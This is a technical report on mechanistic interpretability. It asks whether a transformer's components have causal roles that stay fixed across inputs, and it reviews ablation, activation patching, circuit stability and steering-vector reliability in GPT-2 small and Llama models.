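# Whether the parts of a neural network have causal roles that hold across inputs

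## Components, ablation and patching

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to explain a neural network's behaviour by breaking its computation into parts. They remove or change one part, measure how the output changes, and use the result to assign the part a role, such as copying names or marking words that have occurred before. The evidence for a role is usually an effect averaged over hundreds or thousands of inputs. The effect on a single input can be larger, smaller or reversed, so it is an open question whether the parts of a network have causal roles that hold across inputs.

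Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. The one-line form in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), for token position $t$ and layer $\ell$, is

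$$r_t^{(\ell+1)} = r_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}$$

that is, the old vector plus the output of an attention layer plus the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. No layer overwrites the stream. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask what it would have been with one of the terms missing or altered, and the methods below all do some version of this.

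Each attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI that has served as the field's standard test animal, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. "Head 9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. A head moves information between token positions, and its output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The weights $A_{ij}$, which sum to 1 over the positions up to $i$, form the attention pattern and determine where the head reads. The matrix product $W_O W_V$ determines what the head writes from what it reads. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two halves are separable. The distinction matters for claims about fixed roles because $W_O W_V$ is the same matrix on every input, while the head recomputes $A_{ij}$ from the contents of the stream. A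 trained head therefore applies the same writing rule to whatever its attention pattern selects. The attention pattern is easier to inspect because anyone can plot it. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the written half as the opaque one.

An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, puts each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the stream. Each of the intermediate numbers is a neuron, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A feature is a direction in the network's activations that researchers take to stand for one property of the input, such as "this text is in French". They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

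In this report, a component is any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on. It can be an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron, a feature, or an edge, which is the connection that carries one part's output to another.

### A running example

One task in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced this task, called indirect object identification, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They generated such sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

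The usual output measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small. A difference of that size means the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3% of the sentences.

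There are two reasons to prefer the logit difference to the probability of "Mary". First, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a head that raises the logits of all names equally. The head matters to the sentence but doesn't help determine which name comes next, and subtracting one logit from the other removes its effect. Second, components add to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of the stream, so a component that always writes the same thing gets about the same score each time. By contrast, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). However, the logit difference falls whether the "Mary" logit goes down or the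 "John" logit goes up, so one has to look at the two separately to know which happened.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative and then running the rest of the network. Three kinds of replacement are common.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on the component's usual output as if it were a constant, and Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results.

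Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies within the set and keeps whatever is constant. If a head always outputs a signal that a name comes next together with the particular name, the mean keeps the signal but blurs the name. The choice of reference set therefore determines what the ablation removes. In every sentence of the indirect object task, one name occurs twice, so a mean over those sentences would preserve that fact, which is a clue to the answer. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template to preserve the grammar.

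Resample ablation puts in the output that the component had on a different, matched input, called the counterfactual or corrupted input. It is one form of activation patching, which goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual input and save the component's activation.
2. Run the model on the original input, but overwrite the component's activation with the saved one.
3. Compare the logit difference with that of an undisturbed run on the original input.

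Only what differs between the two inputs can show up in the result. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt a sentence of this kind and what each of them traces. Carried over to the running example, three of them look like this:

| Counterfactual input | What changes | Which components it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to | Which of the two names repeats | Those that carry the identity or position of the indirect object |
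| When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave an apple to | No name repeats | Those that depend on the repetition itself |
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave an apple to | All names change and none repeats | Nearly everything relevant to the task |

A head that only signals that a name comes next would have no effect under any of the three, because all of them require a name. Mueller and colleagues write that the counterfactual input largely defines the task.

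Patching also works in the other direction, by inserting an activation saved from the original input into the run on the counterfactual input and checking whether this restores the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and the version in the numbered steps noising. The two methods can find different components. If the answer requires both component A and component B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both, while denoising A alone restores nothing because B still carries the wrong information. If either component is enough on its own, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. Real transformers contain both arrangements. Noising tests whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour with everything else left in place, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

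### The effect on one input and the average effect

Write $m(x)$ for the logit difference on input $x$ with the model intact, and $m(x;\, c \leftarrow a)$ for the logit difference on the same input when the value $a$ replaces the output of component $c$. The single-input effect of $c$ is

$$E_c(x, a) = m(x) - m(x;\, c \leftarrow a)$$

and the average effect over $n$ inputs, each with its own replacement, is

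$$\bar{E}_c = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} E_c(x_i, a_i)$$

The formula includes the replacement because the effect is undefined without it. The same head on the same sentence has one effect under zero ablation and a different one under each replacement in the table above. The report later covers how much these effects differ in practice.

A component's effect here is the intact value minus the value with its output replaced. If the logit difference for the apple sentence is 4 with a head in place and 3 with its output replaced, the head's effect is +1, and the head was pushing towards "Mary". A negative effect means that the head was pushing towards "John". Papers differ on the order of subtraction, so readers have to check it in each one. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) subtracts the intact run from the patched one, so helpful components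 get negative scores. An important head also appears as a drop in the plots of Wang and colleagues. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measures accuracy and uses intact minus ablated. Some papers report loss, which is lower when the model predicts better, so a helpful component gets a positive score if the order is replaced minus intact.

### Circuits, faithfulness and overlap

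A single component rarely carries out a whole task. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think produces a behaviour. Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small for the indirect object task, in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others reduce later heads' attention to "John", and the last group copies the remaining name to the output.

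Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is replaced. Wang and colleagues computed it as a gap between averages. The full model's mean logit difference was 3.56, the circuit's differed from it by 0.46, and so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance. (They left all MLP layers running, which means that the 26 heads did not manage this by themselves.) Mueller and colleagues use a ratio,

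$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

in which $N$ is the full network, $C$ the circuit, and $\varnothing$ the network with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing and 1 that it matches the full model on the measure.

A gap between averages can make a circuit look closer to the full model than it is. A circuit that overshoots the model on half of the sentences and undershoots by the same amount on the other half would get a perfect score. Mistakes cannot cancel in the circuit error that Méloux and colleagues also report, which is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different predictions.

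To compare two circuits, researchers often use the Jaccard overlap, the number of items that the two share divided by the number that occur in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A circuit of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 and a circuit of heads 9.9, 10.0 and 10.7 share two of their four distinct heads, so their overlap is 0.5. Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with no heads in common score 0. Li and Subramani use this measure to compare circuits for different tasks, while Méloux and colleagues use it to compare circuits found for the same task with resampled data or altered settings.

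### How a head gets its name

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential study, used ablation to measure what induction heads contribute to a model. An induction head continues repeated text. If "A B" occurred earlier and the current token is "A", the head attends to the earlier "B" and raises its logit. The researchers zeroed the output of one head at a time in a series of small models, a procedure they called "loosely similar to a genetic 'knockout' experiment in biology". They ran each ablation on 10,000 text examples and measured, among other things, the change in the model's in-context learning score, which is the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th. This gave each head a single number for its effect on the score. In small models without MLP layers, almost all of the in-context learning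 appeared to come from induction heads.

Wang and colleagues followed much the same routine for the indirect object task, with more steps after the ranking. They used a refinement called path patching, which replaced only each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution from a matching sentence that had three random names. They averaged the change in logit difference over many sentences and looked for the largest changes in either direction. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, so their average effects were positive. Replacing heads 10.7 and 11.10 increased it, so theirs were negative. They then found that the first three heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. A separate test examined what the heads write when they attend fully to a name. That name was among the five tokens they promoted most in over 95%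 of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called these three the Name Mover Heads, and the other two, which write against the names they attend to, the Negative Name Mover Heads.

The copying test makes this stronger evidence than a ranking alone, because it tests the head's rule for writing and doesn't depend on the size of its effect. The other figures are averages over sentences, so an attention weight of 0.59 could mean about 0.59 on every sentence, or nearly 1 on some and nearly 0 on the rest. When Zhang and Nanda automated the search, they averaged each head's effect over 500 prompts and flagged any head at least two standard deviations from the mean across heads. That threshold doesn't measure how much any one head's effect varies between prompts.

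Two heads with the same average effect can have different effects on individual inputs. Suppose one head has effects of +1, +1 and +1 on three sentences and another has +4, +1 and −2. Both average +1 and would get the same place in the ranking, but the second head pushes towards the wrong name on the third sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patching result does not extend beyond the distribution of prompts used to obtain it. This example shows that the average may not hold for individual prompts within that distribution either. Méloux and colleagues treat the effect as a random variable that depends on which input and counterfactual are drawn, and the average as an estimate of its mean.

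## Four things that could stay fixed across inputs

The claim that a head "moves names" on every input could mean four things: removing the head always lowers the logit difference by the same amount, removing it always lowers the logit difference by some amount, the head always does the same thing with what it reads, or the model always uses the head for this task. Each claim needs its own evidence, and one can be true of a component when the others are false.

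### The claims and what would refute them

Fix a component $c$, a set of inputs $X$, and a replacement $a$ for each input. As before, $E_c(x, a)$ is the single-input effect.

The size claim is that $|E_c(x, a)|$ is the same for every $x$ in $X$. Any two inputs with effects of different sizes refute it. Nobody expects a trained network to pass this test exactly, so it is more useful to measure how much the effects vary. Méloux and colleagues do this with the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the effects divided by the absolute value of their mean. The CV is 0 if all effects are equal. Because it uses signed effects, it depends on their direction as well as their size. For example, effects of +2 and −2 have the same size, but their mean is 0, so the CV is undefined.

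The direction claim is that $E_c(x, a)$ has the same sign for every $x$ in $X$. A single input with the opposite sign refutes it, however large the average effect, and some real heads do reverse sign. A small spread limits how often this can happen. By Cantelli's inequality, the effect can be zero or opposite to its mean on at most $\mathrm{CV}^2/(1+\mathrm{CV}^2)$ of the inputs, which is a fifth for a coefficient of 0.5 and half for a coefficient of 1. These are upper bounds, so a component with a coefficient of 1 may never reverse.

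The operation claim is about what the component does, not what follows from it. If the component reads $z_c(x)$ on input $x$ and writes $h_c(x)$, the claim is that one rule $g$ gives $h_c(x) = g(z_c(x))$ for every $x$ in $X$. For a given $g$, an input on which the component writes something else would refute the claim. But if $g$ can be any rule, nothing can refute it, so the claim needs to restrict $g$.

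The membership claim is that the component $c$ belongs to the mechanism for a task on every input of that task. A set of components is sufficient on $x$ if it reproduces the model's logit difference to within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ when everything outside the set is replaced. Then $c$ belongs to the mechanism on $x$ if some sufficient set stops being sufficient once $c$ is also replaced. This definition allows for backups. If heads A and B can each reproduce the logit difference alone, A on its own is sufficient and the empty set isn't, so A belongs to the mechanism, and so does B.

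One sufficient set that depends on $c$ confirms membership on an input. To refute it, one must show that no such set exists, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small alone form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ sets. In practice, researchers trace one circuit per input and compare the results. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) did this for the indirect object task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clearly separated clusters, depending on which of the two names came first. A head that appeared in every circuit in one cluster and none in the other would be good evidence, though not proof, against the membership claim for the whole task, because the tracing might have missed a backup. A circuit computed from scores averaged over a dataset can't provide such evidence. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that examples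 of one task can rely on different mechanisms, and that averaging merges these into a single circuit.

### Why some fixed rule always exists

Because a trained network's weights are fixed, one formula with the same four matrices always gives the output of a head in GPT-2 small. That formula is a rule $g$ that holds for every input, but it contains 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 numbers, and a head with random weights would satisfy the operation claim just as well. For a finite set of inputs, a list of every input with its output is also a rule, and it doesn't require the weights.

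Leibniz described the general problem in 1686, in a passage that Chaitin quotes in *Leibniz, Information, Math and Physics*. If someone jots down points at random on a sheet of paper, some line that follows a fixed rule will always pass through all of them in order, so the existence of such a rule doesn't make the points regular. Chaitin therefore treats a theory as a computer program that calculates the data, and says that the data have no theory if no such program is substantially smaller than the data.

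In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to neural networks. They judge an explanation by its faithfulness and complexity, and base their framework on minimum description length, the principle of preferring the explanation that takes the least space to state. For a single component, this suggests that the rule plus a list of its exceptions should be much shorter than a list of everything the component writes. "Write the name you attend to" is a candidate rule, and "Write the name you attend to in prose, and the closing bracket in code" is a longer one. Each added case lengthens the description, but there is no sharp line between one operation with a condition attached and two operations.

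A short rule may fit only the inputs used to find it, so it also has to predict what the component writes on new ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of a child who sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. One hypothesis is that the child judges each pair separately and then compares the two judgments. If so, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided the child can tell up from down. A child who failed would at best have represented sameness within a limited domain.

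An experiment by Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, suggests that the demand for shortness is still needed even when prediction succeeds. They studied tests of whether a network carries out a given algorithm. These tests need a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network fits any algorithm, under assumptions including that no layer loses information about the input and that the network solves the task.

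They then trained such maps for a simple algorithm that works out the order of the names in an indirect object sentence and uses it to pick the answer. To score a map, they patched in internal values from other sentences and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. With a nonlinear map, agreement reached 100% on language models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so the fit must have come from the map. The score came from held-out sentences, so the maps did work on new inputs of the same kind. A linear map came close to full agreement only on a fully trained model.

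Sutter and colleagues conclude that such tests are vacuous without assumptions about how networks encode information. Geiger and colleagues would still say that the network implements the algorithm, but they deny that every true statement of this kind explains much. On either view, the length of the rule has to include the length of any translation. To have content, the operation claim must therefore say that a short rule predicts what the component writes on inputs not used to find the rule. The claim fails if the predictions fail, or if the list of exceptions keeps growing with the number of inputs.

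### The effect as sensitivity times change

Even a component with a short and perfectly reliable rule should have effects that vary. Write $m_x(v)$ for the logit difference on input $x$ when the component's output is $v$. The effect is then $m_x(h_c(x)) - m_x(a)$, and to a first approximation

$$E_c(x, a) \approx \nabla m_x(h_c(x)) \cdot (h_c(x) - a)$$

The gradient $\nabla m_x$ is the output's sensitivity to the component, or how much the logit difference changes per unit of change in the component's activation. The other factor is the change in activation that the replacement causes.

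Both depend on the input. The change depends on what the component read and on the chosen replacement, while the sensitivity depends on what the later layers do with the component's output, which in turn depends on everything else in the residual stream. For the effect to stay constant, both factors would have to stay constant or their variations would have to cancel, for example if the component wrote 1 where the sensitivity was 2 and wrote 2 where the sensitivity was 1. (Here and below the replacement is 0, so the change equals what the component writes.)

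Researchers also use the approximation to measure components' effects, because one gradient calculation covers every component at once. This method is called attribution patching, and its estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with exact patching effects for edges and found a fairly weak relation, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the leading error term as half the curvature of the output measure along the change, and trace most of it to nonlinearities in the later layers. When this error term is about as large as the estimate, it can change the estimate's size or even its sign.

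This happens in attention, where softmax turns scores into weights. *AtP* (2024) points out that the gradient is a poor predictor where softmax is saturated, meaning that the weights are close to 0 or 1 and barely respond to small changes in the scores. For a weight of 0.01, the gradient implies that raising the score by 5 adds about 0.05 to the weight, but the true increase is about 0.59. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) says that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large when its score rises by roughly $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 4.6 in this case.

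The argument about variation doesn't depend on the approximation being good. If one averages the sensitivity over all the points on the straight line from $a$ to $h_c(x)$, the equation becomes exact for any smooth measure:

$$E_c(x, a) = \left( \int_0^1 \nabla m_x\big(a + t\,(h_c(x) - a)\big)\, dt \right) \cdot (h_c(x) - a)$$

The effect is still a product of two factors, and both still depend on the input.

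### One operation with irregular effects

Suppose a component writes 2 when a name is repeated and 0 otherwise. Later layers multiply this value by a number that depends on the rest of the input and add the result to the logit difference.

| Input | Name repeated? | Component writes | Later layers multiply by | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2 | +1 | +2 |
| 2 | Yes | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | No | 0 | +1 | 0 |
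| 4 | Yes | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The mean effect is 0 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(4+4+0+0)/4} \approx 1.41$. A search that ranks components by average effect would discard this one. The size claim and the direction claim are both false. However, the component performs the same operation on every input, and a one-line rule predicts everything it writes.

The two zero effects have different causes. On input 4, the later layers multiply by 0, so no replacement could change the model's output. On input 3, the component's output happens to equal the replacement. If the replacement were 2, taken from a sentence with a repeated name, the effect would be $1 \times (0 - 2) = -2$. The component's 0 indicates that no name is repeated, and the model's output depends on that. An effect of zero under one replacement is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part.

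Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, found a similar pattern in a system whose workings are fully known. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, removing any one of 1,565 others made no difference, and some transistors were necessary for only one game. The transistors implement simple functions such as adders, and each follows the same rule in every game, but the games differ in how much they depend on the result. Calling a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" because only that game needs it would therefore misdescribe what it does.

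In a trained language model, the sign of a weight's effect on the loss can also vary across inputs. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer in which they could calculate the direct connection from each input token to each output logit. Each connection is a fixed number. One that adds to the logit of "T" whenever the current token is "IN" lowers the loss where "T" comes next and raises it where "E" does, as in "ACETYLCHOLINE". They found that a single weight typically lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it on others, so it takes a lot of text to establish even the sign of its average effect.

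### A steady effect from different operations

The reverse case is easy to construct because the logit difference combines two logits. Suppose that another component has these effects:

| Input | Change in the right name's logit | Change in the wrong name's logit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The component attends to the right name and copies it on inputs 1 and 3, but on inputs 2 and 4 it attends to the wrong name and lowers that name's logit. The mean effect is 1 and the standard deviation is 0, so the size claim and the direction claim both hold. The difference in behavior is visible only when each name's logit is measured separately.

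Favouring the right name by 1 on every input doesn't show that the component has a single operation, because an operation has to connect what the component writes with what it reads. If a short condition on what it reads predicted when it copies and when it suppresses, we could fairly describe it as having one operation with a condition. Without such a condition, the constant effect is a coincidence of these four inputs, and we have no reason to expect +1 on a fifth.

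### Which claims imply which

The table shows whether a claim that holds on every input guarantees another.

| If this holds | Same size? | Same direction? | Same operation? | Membership? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | – | No | No | Yes, if the size exceeds $\varepsilon$ |
| Same direction | No | – | No | Only if every effect also exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size |
| Same operation | No | No | – | No |
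| Membership | No | No | No | – |

If replacing $c$ moves the logit difference by more than $\varepsilon$, then $c$ belongs to the mechanism, because the full network is a sufficient set and stops being sufficient without $c$. The converse fails because a backup can belong to the mechanism but have no effect when removed alone.

Membership also doesn't determine what a component does. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) notes that a head used in several tasks often produces different outputs in each. This suggests that the head's role changes between tasks but doesn't prove it, since a copying head also produces different outputs for "Mary" and "Paris" while following one rule.

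Circuit membership can also change across inputs while the computation as a whole stays the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a sequence-copying task, using separate sets of common and rare tokens. The circuits differed in their edges, but the edges that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. Internal representations from one set of tokens could also substitute for those from another.

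## How much a component's effect varies from input to input

An average effect doesn't show how much the effect varies from input to input. Seeing that variation requires measuring the effect on each input separately and looking at the spread. Méloux and colleagues did this for the edges of GPT-2 small. Other researchers did something similar for steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

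### Exact effects in GPT-2 small

On each input, Méloux and colleagues patched one edge at a time and recorded the change in the output measure. They used no gradients in this step, so each score is exact for its pair of inputs. The method takes two runs of the model per edge and input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in this analysis, so each input took about 65,000 runs, and the amount of computation kept them from repeating the analysis on larger models. They mention only the indirect object task when they describe this analysis in the main text, but the limitations section and appendix show that they also computed exact scores for Greater-Than, a task in which the model has to predict a year later than the one in the prompt.

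The standard deviation of an edge's effects across inputs was often close to half their mean. An edge that adds 0.2 to the logit difference on average would then typically add between 0.1 and 0.3 on a given input.

The same comparison with attribution patching, the gradient approximation, often gave coefficients of variation above 1. Both the mean and the standard deviation were generally smaller than for the exact effects, but the mean shrank more. Much of the spread in gradient scores therefore doesn't reflect spread in the effects themselves. Most searches for circuits rely on gradient scores, which on their own make edges' effects look much less consistent across inputs than they are.

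Some of the remaining spread may also come from something other than the edge. Each input has its own counterfactual, so the coefficient mixes variation between inputs with variation between replacements. For Greater-Than, the output measure is a difference of probabilities, so the effect of the same change in the logits depends on the starting probabilities.

### How often the sign would reverse

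Méloux and colleagues report a mean and a standard deviation for each edge, but no count of the inputs on which its effect changes sign. The coefficient of variation doesn't determine that count. If the effects followed a normal distribution, the share of inputs with the opposite sign would be

$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{1}{\mathrm{CV}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This gives about 2.3% for a coefficient of 0.5 and about 16% for a coefficient of 1. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has shown that the effects are normal, and other distributions with the same coefficient give very different answers:

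| Distribution of the effects | Reversals at CV = 0.5 | Reversals at CV = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma (skewed, always positive) | 0% | 0% |
| Normal | 2.3% | 16% |
| Worst case allowed by Cantelli's inequality | just under 20% | just under 50% |

Settling the matter would require the distribution of each edge's effects across inputs. A single cluster of effects well clear of zero would support the direction claim for that edge. A second cluster below zero would refute the claim and suggest that the inputs fall into two kinds, which one could then try to tell apart. If only a few effects fell just below zero, the claim would be strictly false, but the exceptions would matter little to what the edge does on the task.

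Méloux and colleagues conclude from the spread that a component's causal effect is "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property". The effect is a random variable only in a fairly weak sense. The score is the same every time for a given input and counterfactual, so the randomness comes only from drawing them from a dataset. Anything that depends on the input is a random variable in this sense, including the model's answer. The contrast with a fixed property is also too sharp, because the mean effect and the full spread of effects over a stated distribution of inputs are both fixed properties of the model and that distribution.

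Whether 0.5 counts as volatile is a matter of degree. An effect that is equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum has a coefficient of 0.58, and it never changes sign. The exact scores show that the size of an edge's effect can vary between inputs. They don't settle whether its direction can also vary, and they aren't evidence about whether the components at either end of the edge follow one rule.

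### From varying effects to varying circuits

An average effect can be estimated precisely even when the effect varies widely between inputs. The standard error of a mean over $n$ independent inputs is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so with 100 inputs it is 5% of the mean if the coefficient of variation is 0.5, and 15% if it is 1.5. This error becomes a problem when a search keeps only the edges with the highest averages, because a slight change in the data can reorder edges near the cutoff and change which ones are kept.

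Méloux and colleagues tested how much this matters with three tasks (the two above and subject-verb agreement) and three models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version). They searched for circuits mainly with a refinement of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the original and the counterfactual input. To vary the data, they drew 100 bootstrap samples from the original dataset with replacement, so that each left out some inputs and repeated others. They also drew new datasets from a wider distribution and paraphrased the prompts. The mean Jaccard overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.561 under bootstrap, 0.790 on new datasets and 0.799 under paraphrase. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges.

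These three averages don't cover the same cases. The first two include eight combinations of model and task, and the third only five, because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement task. One of the eight is also trivial: the circuit for agreement in GPT-2 small has a single edge, and its overlap is always 1. Restricting all three averages to the five shared combinations, using the values in the paper's appendix, changes the picture somewhat:

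| Change to the data | Overlap as reported | Overlap, five shared cases | Circuit error, five shared cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrase | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The bootstrap result is worse than it first looked. It is also puzzling, because bootstrap resampling is meant to imitate drawing a new dataset of the same size, so the first two rows should be similar. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable under changes in the prompts than individual edges are under sampling noise. Another possibility is that the original and new datasets differ in size or content. In Llama-3.2-1B, circuits for the indirect object task disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs under bootstrap but on only 15% with new datasets, a gap that is hard to attribute to resampling alone.

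The search settings matter at least as much as the data. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations on the instruction-tuned Llama model and compared each resulting circuit with the median one. For Greater-Than, one configuration's circuit had an overlap of 0.086 with the median circuit. Given their sizes (10 and 28 edges), the two shared three edges, yet they reproduced the model's predictions about equally well, with circuit errors of 0.20 and 0.19. For the indirect object task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, or one shared edge, but both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs, so their low overlap is weak evidence about the model.

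Results for GPT-2 small were more consistent. On the indirect object task, three of the seven configurations gave the same 20-edge circuit. But a fourth gave a five-edge circuit that had about the same error and shared only one edge with the 20-edge circuit.

The choice of counterfactual also changes the circuit. Méloux and colleagues made counterfactuals by adding random noise to the input embeddings of GPT-2 small. The circuits changed with the amount of noise, and their overlap varied most, relative to its mean, at an amplitude of about 0.2. Small and large disturbances travel through partly different edges, so there may be no single correct circuit to find.

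Even so, the selection of edges is far from random. Across 330 circuits found for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small with many combinations of settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared. The most frequent edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the logits, was in 91.5% of the circuits, and the fiftieth most frequent was in 49%. This looks more like a small core with a changing periphery than a new mechanism each time. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap is at least 0.8 under at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of their eight cases, only the single-edge circuit meets this threshold.

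### The same vector added to every input

Steering experiments come closer to the missing count of reversals. In contrastive activation addition, the most studied method, researchers collect pairs of texts that do and don't show some behaviour, such as agreeing with the user regardless of the facts. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations on the two sides,

$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( a_i^{+} - a_i^{-} \right)$$

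and they add $\lambda v$ to the residual stream at one layer while the model answers new questions. The effect on one question is the steered logit difference minus the unsteered one, where the logit difference is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. A negative effect means that steering backfired.

Under ablation, both the change in activation and the output's sensitivity to it vary with the input. Steering makes the same change $\lambda v$ on every input, so any variation in its effect must come from the sensitivity, that is, from how the later layers respond to the vector in different contexts.

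A component's effect varies widely from input to input. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on 40 multiple-choice datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they measured the logit difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line, whose slope they called the question's steerability. Every behaviour had a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. On several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Where the median slope was low, the slopes often formed two clusters, and in some cases one of them was negative.

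*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 500 test questions for each. Steering pushed the logit difference the wrong way on about a third of all questions, although the average effect over the datasets was positive. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. If the effects within a dataset were normally distributed, a share of 3% would correspond to a coefficient of variation of about 0.5, and a third to about 2.3. But the two clusters that Tan and colleagues found show that a normal distribution is a poor fit for the very datasets where steering fails most often.

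*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that steering at standard strengths didn't meaningfully change the logit difference for about a quarter of prompts. The paper calls these prompts "anti-steerable", a term that Braun and colleagues use for reversals. Multiplying the steering vector by 8 almost always produced a shift, but the completions often became incoherent or went off topic.

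### What separates the inputs where steering backfires

Part of the variation comes from superficial features of the answer options. On some datasets, whether the answer showing the behaviour was labelled "A" or "B" predicted much of the variation in steerability, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced their datasets so that each label marked that answer equally often. Whether that answer was "Yes" or "No" also predicted much of the variation on some datasets. The favoured label differed between datasets, and on many of them most of the variance remained unexplained.

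A vector's measured effects can form two clusters even when the vector does the same thing on every question. Suppose a vector always adds 1 to the logit of "B" and does nothing else. Its measured effect is +1 on the half of the questions where "B" is the answer that shows the behaviour, and −1 on the half where "A" is.
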